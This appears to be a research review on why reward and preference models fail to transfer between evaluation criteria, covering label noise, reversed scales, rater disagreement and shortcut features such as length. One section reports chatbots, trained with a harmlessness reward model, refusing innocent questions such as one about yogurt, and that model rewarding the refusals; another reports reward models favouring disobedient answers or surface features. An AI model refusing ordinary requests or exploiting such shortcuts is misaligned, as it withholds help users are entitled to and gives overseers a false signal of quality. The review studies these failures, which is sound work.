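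A defender of the agreement view can accept all of this. A careful version of the view defines overlap for two criteria on a given set of pairs, and the table shows that transfer closely follows overlap defined this way. I think this defense is correct, but it makes the view much less useful for prediction.

To forecast accuracy on hard pairs, a researcher needs to know how the criteria overlap on those pairs. Measuring this overlap requires labels for the held-out criterion on the same pairs, which are difficult to label.

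### Criteria for steps of reasoning

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria for judging each step of a model's reasoning into four groups. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and any documents supplied with it, and valid if it contains no error of logic or calculation. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs, so adding 42 to 16 is incoherent if the 42 appears without explanation. It has utility if it helps reach the right answer.

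Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results to see whether evaluator models that are good at judging one criterion are also good at judging another. Performance on validity correlated strongly with performance on coherence, less strongly with utility (R² = 0.69), and weakly with groundedness.

Each data point in these correlations is an evaluator's results on two tests, not a step with two labels, so the correlations don't measure overlap in the sense of the arcsine rule. A capable evaluator will tend to do well on both tests, even if no step fails both criteria. The data on validity and coherence come from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to contain a particular type of error, such as a contradiction between steps (a failure of validity) or a missing premise (a failure of coherence).

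Song and colleagues' table of results allows a rough check on whether general ability explains the link. Across the 14 open reward models in the table, scores for detecting contradictions correlate at 0.92 with scores for detecting missing premises but at only 0.53 with scores for detecting redundant steps, so general ability can't fully explain the link. But the close link between validity and coherence holds mainly for models trained to score steps. Across the seven open chatbots that Song and colleagues prompted to act as judges, the correlation between contradiction and missing-premise scores is 0.55. One of these chatbots, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, scored 71.6 on contradictions, close to the best in its group, but 47.4 on missing premises.

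Better evidence comes from comparing training labels. Lee and Hockenmaier report that, among reward models built on the same base model, those trained on utility were significantly worse at judging validity than those trained on validity. Utility labels are typically estimates of how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from a given step, and a flawed step can still lead to the right answer. On one set of olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an invalid step. The two criteria therefore overlap less as problems get harder, which must be true if the agreement view is to explain the failure. Training only on examples that scored well on both criteria produced a strong model.

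### How closely ratings of the same outputs agree

Some methods for training reward models assume that criteria are positively correlated. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), for example, assumes that scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence rise with overall preference, because better responses tend to be better in several ways at once. The correlations researchers have measured are often positive but seldom high enough for good transfer.

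In *CLIN* (2026), people rated 200 short Persian literary texts on six criteria. Creativity correlated with originality at 0.58 and with elaboration at 0.25. By the arcsine rule, a perfect judge of creativity would rank about 70% of pairs correctly by originality and 58% by elaboration. These accuracies are close to the range of HEAP's more successful transfers. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.74, between two of its rubric's five criteria, those on data integrity and correct execution. By the same rule, a perfect judge of one would rank 76.5% of pairs correctly by the other. The study concludes that its five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities.

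Other criteria are almost uncorrelated. In a dataset of generated images, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) found that aesthetic scores had correlations of −0.07 to 0.01 with human preference and with two automatic measures of image quality. Some criteria clearly conflict, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.46 between scientific rigour and chat, but it calculated this from the weights its models assigned to each attribute, not from two ratings of the same text.

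Even when two criteria are measured on the same outputs, a correlation between them may reflect a third quality. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the scores of two reward models with a measure of how legible a model's reasoning is. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.26. On problems that all 12 models had solved, they shrank to −0.09 and −0.08, so most of the apparent conflict between reward and legibility came from differences in correctness.

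Raters can also cause overlap through the halo effect, in which their general impression of a work influences their scores for its separate qualities. Psychologists have documented this effect in human ratings since at least 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that research as a reason to have AI judges assess one criterion at a time.

Halo can produce transfer between unrelated criteria. If two qualities are unrelated but 30% of the variation in each set of ratings comes from the same general impression, the ratings correlate at 0.3. A model that learned one set perfectly would then reach about 60% on the other because it had learned something about what raters like, without learning anything about the held-out quality. Halo is an obvious possible explanation for the success of "choose-or-not" in HEAP, which shared its annotators with "best" and "suitability".

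It is hard to say how large the effect is in practice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined essays that trained human raters had scored on several traits. The raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, but this isn't evidence of halo by itself, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effect of each essay's overall quality. The remaining correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges. The estimate depends too much on the method to establish how much of the overlap between human ratings is real.

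The results for AI judges are clearer because Sunkavalli could change the procedure while keeping the essays the same. Asking for each score in a separate call lowered the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. At least some of the overlap in AI-generated labels therefore comes from how the judge was asked, and a preference model trained on those labels would learn it.

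### Why transfer can differ by direction

Transfer between two criteria needn't be equally strong in both directions, although the simplest version of the agreement view predicts that it should be, because a correlation is the same in both directions. For instance, Lee and Hockenmaier describe a failure of transfer from utility to validity, which doesn't guarantee an equal failure from validity to utility.

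Transfer between two criteria can be stronger in one direction partly because models learn some criteria better than others. Suppose two criteria correlate at 0.5, and a model can learn the first to 85% accuracy but the second to only 60%. If its errors are unrelated to the other criterion, training on the first gives about 65% on the second, while training on the second gives about 55% on the first. The two directions are also often tested on different pairs. In the 2022 experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, one test used ordinary requests and the other used attempts to provoke harm, so the criteria had a separate rate of agreement for each set of conversations.

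Under the simple rule, differences in learning can change the size of the transfer but not its sign. So if both criteria can be learned from their own labels and the test pairs are the same, transfer cannot succeed in one direction and reverse in the other. Such a case would be strong evidence against the rule.

The rule also implies that when two criteria agree, learning one better should improve accuracy on the other. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) found a possible exception. It trained preference models to recognise specific behavioural traits and tested them on 500 comparisons of general harmlessness. Larger models were better at identifying the traits but less accurate on general harmlessness. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, still beat a model trained only on helpfulness. That doesn't prove that the traits agree with harmlessness, because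 training on helpfulness alone can push accuracy on harmlessness below chance.

The decline may have occurred because the smaller models had learned a broad sense of what sounds harmful, which transfers well, while the larger ones had learned the narrower traits they were trained on. If so, the smaller models' errors on the traits were related to harmlessness and contributed to the transfer, whereas the simple formula assumes that such errors are random with respect to harmlessness.

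## The view that differences in annotation explain the failures

Researchers measure the overlap between two criteria by comparing two sets of labels. If annotators labeled something other than what the criterion's name suggests, a model can score badly without having misjudged the text. Proponents of the annotation view of failed transfer therefore look for a fault in the labels before looking for one in the model.

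The case for this view is strongest when datasets use the same name for a criterion. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF are both supposed to cover harmlessness, but their raters answered different questions, and neither set of labels reliably separates safe answers from unsafe ones. If changing the dataset alone can change what "harmless" means, low accuracy on a differently named criterion isn't enough to conclude that the new criterion caused the failure.

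Labels can differ in which end of the scale is good, how researchers turn ratings into pairs and handle ties, who the raters are, and what instructions they get. Some of these differences act like random errors while others push many labels in the same direction, so they affect accuracy differently.

### What random errors do to accuracy

Suppose a model puts a share a of the test pairs in the right order, and raters mislabel a share e of the pairs at random. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), and when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. Adding these gives

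observed accuracy = 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

Random label errors multiply a model's distance from 50% accuracy by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. A model with 80% true accuracy, tested on labels with 20% errors, scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 68%. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, a model that is better than guessing still scores above 50% on average. Random errors can make a good model look mediocre, but they can't produce a score as far below 50% as the 28.50% for the offensiveness of counter-narratives in HEAP.

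Random errors in the test labels shrink the advantage over guessing by the same factor for every model tested on them, which limits how much these errors can explain. Cleaning the test labels for the stance of counter-narratives would raise the advantage in the same proportion for direct and cross-task training, so cross-task training would still have only about 6% of the advantage of direct training. Noisy test labels are a reasonable explanation when a model can't learn a criterion even from that criterion's own labels, but a poor one for stance, which BART learned well from direct training.

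Random errors in the training labels usually do less harm. If 80% of raters would prefer answer A, the same 20% error rate leaves 68% of the labels favouring A. With enough data, the model still learns the right order, but with a smaller gap between the scores.

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, but raters err most when two outputs are close. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, points out that a forced choice between similar outputs makes raters break ties subjectively, and that rating scales have a similar problem at the boundary between two scores. Models are also less accurate on close pairs, so label errors there lower measured accuracy less. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easy half of the pairs right and 65% of the hard half, for an average of 80%. If all the label errors fall in the hard half, 40% of those labels are wrong and the model scores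 53% on them. Its measured accuracy over all pairs is then 74%, compared with 68% if the same number of errors were spread evenly.

Errors can also follow a pattern. If raters favour longer answers whatever the criterion, accuracy can fall below 50%.

### A scale that runs the other way

Reversing a scale makes every label wrong, so e is 1 and the observed accuracy becomes 1 − a. Training directly on the criterion won't reveal the mistake, because the training labels are also reversed and the model learns the reversed order. The mistake shows up only when a model trained on other criteria is tested on these labels.

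The offensiveness of counter-narratives fits this pattern. BART learned it from its own labels but ranked it backwards when Mehri and Shwartz held it out. The original scale gave the most offensive replies the highest score, so if the conversion always made the higher number the winner, it would have marked the more offensive reply as the better one. Reversing the labels would bring cross-task accuracy to 71.5%, slightly above the best result for any other criterion.

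In the cross-cluster results, with the labels reversed, accuracy on offensiveness would have fallen from 71.5% to 56% and 55% in the two groups where BART trained only on similar criteria, a drop of 16 to 17 points. Informativeness, from the same dataset, fell by 14 to 16 points in the same groups. The similarity is a further hint, but it could be luck because there were so few test pairs.

The low figure could also come from a real conflict between criteria, since more informative replies to hate speech may be more offensive. Reading a few dozen HEAP pairs would show whether the dataset labels the more offensive reply as the better one.

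### Turning ratings into pairs

Pairwise training needs a winner and a loser, but many datasets begin as ratings or rankings. In *EditScore* (2025), a paper on reward models for image editing, experts sorted edited images into tiers, and the researchers dropped pairs from the same tier because they had no winner. For example, if image 3 is in the top tier, images 1 and 2 in the next, and images 4 and 5 in the last, eight of the ten possible pairs remain.

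Such a conversion assumes that people would have picked the same winners in a side-by-side comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked this by collecting both kinds of judgment on the same chatbot responses. Annotators either rated each response from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, with "equal" as an option. Across 500 pairs that people judged, the two methods gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

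In about three-quarters of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, so the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Both methods named a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, and they named different winners in about a third of those. A model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would therefore score about 66% against the direct comparisons on those pairs. Some of this gap comes from ordinary disagreement between people rather than from the method. In the direct comparisons, one annotator's agreement with the majority of three others was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

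People's ratings tied on 40.8% of the pairs and their direct comparisons tied on 30.9%, so dropping ties also leaves a different set of pairs for each method.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5. They used each to choose the best of 64 responses from a chatbot, then had people judge the chosen responses against those of a reference model. When people compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated each response separately, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.0. The comparison-trained model's advantage of about 6 points therefore disappeared when the judges ‎switched from comparing to rating. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error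 of about 2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern was the same when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found almost no difference between training reward models on ratings and training them on preferences. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, its best ratings-trained model scored 93.0 and its best preference-trained model scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then on preferences gave 93.7, which suggests that each kind of label contained some information the other lacked.

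### Different instructions and different raters

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how the design of an annotation task affects the labels. They randomly assigned each of 917 crowdworkers to one of five layouts and had them label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All the workers read the same definitions. The layouts differed only in the order of the two questions and whether they shared a screen.

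Even these small changes affected the labels. The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the majority labels from any two layouts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60. Kern and colleagues then trained models on the labels from each layout and tested them on all five. None of the results showed an advantage for models tested on labels from their own layout, as would be expected if the quirks of a layout decided transfer. The models' predictions for hate speech also agreed with one another much more than the labels did, with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84. The models apparently learned what the layouts had in common and ignored much of the rest.

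This is good evidence against the idea that any change in annotation spoils transfer. It is less informative about datasets whose creators used different definitions, scales or raters, because Kern and colleagues kept all three fixed.

Different raters may matter more, because much of their disagreement is not error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. From samples of these pairs, the researchers concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a rater could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

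When annotators disagree about how long an answer should be, a majority vote reduces their disagreement to a single label. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, and that training on every individual vote didn't fix this. They didn't test transfer to another dataset, but their results suggest it could fail if the new raters preferred shorter answers, because many labels would then reverse systematically rather than at random.

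However, disagreement between the two groups can lower the score only so far. Even if the second group reversed every divided pair in the dataset with more disagreement and agreed on all the others, a model that matched the first group perfectly would still score 61%. The groups would have to differ far more than this to produce a reversal across a whole dataset.

### How disagreement lowers the ceiling

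Disagreement also makes it hard to say what a good score is. In *TASTE*, panels of five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. *TASTE* reports that one designer matches the other four 74.1% of the time, but its formula includes the designer's own vote. On a three-to-two split, it counts all three designers in the majority as matching, although for each of them the other four votes are tied. Leaving out the designer's own vote and counting ties as half a match lowers the rate to about 60%.

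A small model trained on the designers' labels matched the panel on 61.1% of pairs, which is well short of 74.1% but, by the lower figure, about as good as a designer. The best ready-made model, HPSv2.1, reached only 54.3% after training on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images.

Label noise explains little of that poor result. Suppose the designers share one underlying order, and each departs from it at random on 30% of pairs. Then 17% of votes would be unanimous, 39% four-to-one and 44% three-to-two, close to the real figures, and the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time. Correcting for that error rate with the formula raises the estimated accuracy of HPSv2.1 from 54.3% to only 56%, and that of the small trained model from 61.1% to about 66%.

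The assumption of a shared order has some support. If the designers belonged to camps with opposite tastes, their majority votes should often form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles occurred for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, while random voting would produce them for 21%.

*TASTE* also gives an accuracy ceiling of 76.7%, for a model that is right on all the lopsided votes and guesses on the three-to-two splits. A model that had learned the shared order could exceed this ceiling, because it would do better than chance on those splits.

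### One criterion, three datasets

Real datasets usually differ in several of these respects at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measured the combined effect with three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. Each group includes an Anthropic set from HH-RLHF, which contains simple choices by crowdworkers. The other helpfulness datasets are HelpSteer3, which has graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback, which has scores from GPT-4. The other harmlessness datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which has comparisons of how safe two answers are, and RAIL, which combines several criteria for responsible AI.

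The tables give the accuracy of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama first and Qwen second, when trained on the original labels of one dataset and tested on all three.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 (%) | Anthropic Helpful (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

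| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless (%) | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | RAIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

Training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points compared with training on the target dataset. The average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, and no result in either table was close to a collapse.

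Sometimes the change even helped: models trained on RAIL or Anthropic Harmless did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF.

All the models did comparatively badly on the two Anthropic test sets, even the models trained on them. Noisy labels could explain that, but not why models did worse when they were trained on a different dataset. On Anthropic Helpful, the models trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing by less than half as much as the models trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, and random errors in the test labels would not change that ratio.

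The datasets differ in their texts as well as their annotation protocols, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful.

### Negative transfer and representation anchoring

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* was mainly about a harder setting, in which a large model learns from a small one. A "teacher" with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters trains on half of a dataset and then labels the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter "student" learns from the teacher's labels. The study compares the two in three ways:

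- **Raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on.
- **Out-of-distribution gain** is the same difference on a new dataset.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to the teacher, on the original dataset.

The net score penalises students that improve on other datasets by getting worse on the one they learned from. Under one training method, a Llama student that learned from HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

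The remedy proposed in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* is representation anchoring. It rests on the idea that a pretrained model already has internal features that are useful for judging text in general, and that training on one dataset distorts them. During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same responses, and the student pays a penalty for drifting away from it:

loss = preference loss + λD

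Here D is the average squared distance between the two models' internal states at the final layer, over the tokens of the response, and λ is 0.0001. Anchoring increases training time by about 14%.

Transfer didn't always work. The anchored Qwen student that learned from HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.61 points below its teacher's 59.43%. "Negative transfer" here means that the student did worse than its teacher, not worse than guessing. The teacher's imperfect labels weren't the main problem, because the large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.40%.

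A mismatch between the two datasets' labels can't by itself explain why one student scored below its teacher while the anchored Llama student beat its own by 8.19 points. Both families used the same pair of datasets, so the mismatch was the same for each.

On average, students without anchoring fell 6.37 points short of a model trained directly on the new dataset, and anchoring cut this gap to 5.45 points. Changing datasets accounted for 5.2 points of the gap. Anchoring therefore removed most of the extra loss from learning from a weak teacher but did little to reduce the loss from changing datasets. It might do more for models trained on the original labels, but the study didn't include anchored versions of those.

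One result is harder to explain by differences in annotation. When the Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised its accuracy from 54.42% to 61.15%. The training and test labels stayed the same, so at least part of the original failure must have come from the model.

### A harmlessness model that rewards needless refusals

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained chatbots to balance several objectives, using a harmlessness reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They then scored the chatbots' answers with a second harmlessness model that was not used in training. When the prompt put a heavy weight on harmlessness, the chatbots refused to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The HH-RLHF model rewarded these refusals, but the second model penalised them. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails,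 where the prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response.

A shortage of innocent questions in the training data could explain this failure more simply than the apparent disagreement between two groups of annotators about what harmlessness means. Lee and colleagues don't trace the failure to the labelling. The crowdworkers who supplied HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels were trying to provoke harmful answers, so a refusal was often the better choice. Even if all their labels were correct, a model that saw too few innocent questions could learn to reward refusals everywhere.

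Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving raters the original HH-RLHF instructions and asking them to compare a refusal with a useful answer about yogurt. If the raters chose the refusal, the reward model would have learned their standard. If they chose the answer, the model would have learned to recognise refusals instead of harmlessness.

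## The view that models learn features of the dataset instead of the criterion

Some researchers think preference models learn features of their training data instead of the criterion much of the time. Training lowers the loss through any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it has anything to do with the criterion. A harmlessness model, for example, may reward every refusal because refusals often won in its training data. Researchers call a predictive feature that is unrelated to the criterion a shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reducing reliance on shortcuts, lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases as common ones. On this view, transfer depends on whether the shortcut happens to work for the new criterion.

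Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, once for informativeness and once for clarity, and the longer answer is the more informative one in 70 pairs and the clearer one in 35. A model trained on informativeness that learned only to prefer longer answers would score 70% on informativeness and 35% on clarity. The 70% wouldn't raise suspicion, because many preference models score about that. A model trained on clarity could score 65% on it by learning only to prefer shorter answers. Clarity would then look learnable, and the first model's 35% would look like a reversal, even though neither model had learned anything about informativeness or clarity.

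If the shortcut view is right, transfer depends on how well the new criterion agrees with the shortcut, rather than with the original criterion as the agreement view holds. In the example, informativeness and clarity could agree on as many as 65 pairs, the 35 in which the longer answer wins on both and 30 in which the shorter one does. A perfect judge of informativeness would then score 65% on clarity, while the length rule would still score 35%.

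It is less obvious why a model would keep relying on length. Scoring both answers in every pair equally gives a loss of 0.69, and the best possible length rule lowers that to 0.61. Learning what makes an answer informative could lower it much further, so training doesn't favour length indefinitely. The model still ends up relying on length if length is easier to learn and the training data run out before it learns informativeness, or if length predicts the training labels so well that learning more would barely lower the loss. Several HEAP tasks have only a few hundred training pairs, so a shortage of data is plausible there.

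Useful shortcuts also differ between sets of pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one of its six parts, length and formatting were the dominant predictors. In another, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features predicted the labels. A model that relied on length and formatting could do well on the first part, but those features would not help it on the second.

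### Early evidence from GENIES and fine-tuned judges

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 such shifts. Transfer between unrelated subjects often looked strong. For example, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python problems correctly ranked 84% of answers to US history questions.

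Clymer and colleagues then built tests in which following the instruction no longer meant picking the answer that sounds most normal. Models often preferred the disobedient answer when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. A model trained on US history scored 12.4% when the instructions asked for unhelpful answers, while a model trained on such pairs scored 100%. They concluded that the models had learned to favour text that resembles the internet. They also compared the reward models with a rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable under the pretrained model. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of the test pairs and with the correct labels on 66%.

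One of the 69 changes is almost exactly the length example. The better answer was always the shorter one in the training pairs and the longer one in the test pairs. The published scores imply an accuracy close to zero. The model still failed when a tenth of its training examples came from the set where the longer answer was better, whereas for some other changes six examples out of 650 were enough to alter the outcome. Length may not fully explain the failure, because the predictability rule failed just as badly on these pairs. Another method, which judges answers using the average difference between the model's internal activations for good and bad answers, reached roughly 60%. So the model contained some usable information about which answer was better that ordinary fine-tuning had left unused.

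A year later, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about four chatbots that other researchers had fine-tuned as judges. These judges rivalled GPT-4 on test sets built like their own training data. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, they scored 17% to 47%, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. Scores below 50% show that the judges relied on surface quality, but not how heavily, because the adversarial pairs were selected so that surface quality would mislead.

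Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge on the same data. It nearly matched the larger judge on three of the four test sets, and its verdicts were much closer to that judge's than to GPT-4's. They argue that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers that no longer used the larger model's general abilities. If so, naming a new criterion in the prompt shouldn't help. It didn't help for factuality or toxicity. On factuality, for example, the judge Auto-J scored 58.3% with a prompt about factuality and 59.6% with its usual prompt. But on safety, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%, which the paper doesn't discuss. This means at least one of the judges could still make some use of a criterion stated in its prompt.

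### What reward models memorise

These studies inferred shortcuts from mistakes on specially built tests. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in ordinary preference data by comparing how models rank a pair when they have trained on it and when they have not. They made 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They left out whole users, so that no model trained on some of a person's choices and was then tested on the rest as unseen data.

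The quantity they measured is called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average P(correct) when the pair is in training − average P(correct) when it is held out

P(correct) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. If the 20 models that trained on a pair give it 0.9 on average and the other five give it 0.3, its memorisation is the difference, 0.6. What the models learned from other pairs favoured the response the rater rejected, and the 20 got this pair right only by learning it individually. Memorisation is zero for a pair at 0.9 in both conditions and also for a pair at 0.3 in both, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

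They used two datasets in which people chat with language models and choose between responses. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, and the opening responses in each conversation come from a pool of 21 chatbots. Their subset of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and a single chatbot wrote all the responses. They recorded 84 features of each response, including length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about the users and chatbots. A small network then predicted from these features how well the reward models would do on each pair. On held-out pairs, it explained 52% of the variation in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment.

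In PRISM, the best predictor was which chatbots had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, which usually worked because people favoured mostly the same ones. When a rater preferred the response from a less popular chatbot, the models did much worse on pairs they had not trained on, and only moderately worse on pairs they had. A model like this would lose much of its advantage on a dataset where one chatbot wrote every response.

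Community Alignment has an equivalent finding about raters. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education, and much better after training on those users' choices. Nearly all of these users joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the users' English or in the topics they discussed, and they treat the wave as an artefact of how the dataset was made. That reading is uncertain because education and wave overlap too closely for the data to separate their effects, and less educated users may simply want different answers.

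Length and compliance mattered in both datasets, though compliance mattered more in PRISM. The models ranked unseen pairs well when raters had chosen the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise the pairs in which a shorter one won. They also favoured responses that complied with the request, and had to memorise the pairs in which a refusal won. The harmlessness model trained on HH-RLHF had instead learned to favour refusals. Both preferences fit the shortcut view, since each matches what usually won in the model's own training data.

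The models also memorised pairs more when raters had a strong preference than when the choice was close. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good model would get the obvious pairs right anyway. For PRISM, the training loss may be partly responsible, because it required a wider gap between the scores when the rater's preference was stronger. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

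All of these results are associations, since nobody edited a response to make it longer and checked whether its score rose. The estimates for held-out pairs rest on only five models each, though a smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one, so they probably saw more memorisation than ordinary training would produce. They never tested the models on another dataset or a new criterion, so it is reasonable to infer that these shortcuts would spoil transfer, but the study doesn't show it.

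### Creative writing without the easy signals

If models depend on shortcuts, they should score lower on a test that removes those shortcuts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. The researchers removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

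Four scalar reward models, which output a score directly, averaged 52.7% over the two languages. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, averaged about 65%, a gap of about 12 points. The paper instead compares 52.7% with 81.8%, but the second figure is the English result of a single generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. Reasoning didn't guarantee success, since the weakest generative model scored 50.3% in Chinese, and general-purpose chatbots that reason at length were no better judges than those that don't.

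The paper also reports in its conclusion that individual models ranged from 18.2% to 92% across genres, but those two scores came from different models. AceMath-7B, a reward model built for mathematics, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, and RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 92% on English poetry. Almost every score in the Chinese poetry column is a multiple of one eleventh, so that genre probably has 11 pairs and AceMath-7B got two of them right. With so many combinations of model and genre, guessing would produce a few results that extreme. The English rows for AceMath-7B and another scalar model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, also match exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average to 54.7%.

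That is still a poor result, but it doesn't clearly support the shortcut view. After filtering, the preferred English texts are still longer on average, at 1,450 words against 840 for the others. A few very long texts account for much of that difference, but the preferred texts also have a higher median length, 962 words against 792. A model that mainly rewarded length should probably have scored above 52.7%. The agreement view explains the result at least as well. If both texts are correct, a model that had learned to judge correctness perfectly, without any shortcut, would have no basis for choosing between them.

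The results weaken the older claim that fine-tuning turns any judge into a narrow classifier, since at least one fine-tuned model did well on subjective preferences in both languages. *RM-Distiller* (2026) gives another reason to think the training signal matters. On EvalBiasBench, a test of common biases, a standard Bradley–Terry model did very poorly, while a reward model trained on a generative model's judgments did much better.

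### Domain-invariant training

A more direct remedy is to stop the model from using features that distinguish the training data from the data it will face later. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with DIAL, a method that makes the model's internal representations of the two datasets more similar. Representation anchoring, by contrast, keeps a model close to its pretrained state. DIAL needs labelled pairs from the original dataset (the source) and unlabelled text from the new one (the target).

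The model has two output layers. The usual reward layer trains on the source labels, and a critic learns to tell source texts from target texts by their internal representations. The rest of the network trains to make the critic fail by reducing the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. If this works, the reward layer can't use a feature that exists only in the source.

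Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model in four settings. The last column, averaged from their detailed results, shows how a model performs when trained on the target's own labels.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean text to noisy internet text (accuracy) | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
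| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset (accuracy) | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short pieces of argument to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

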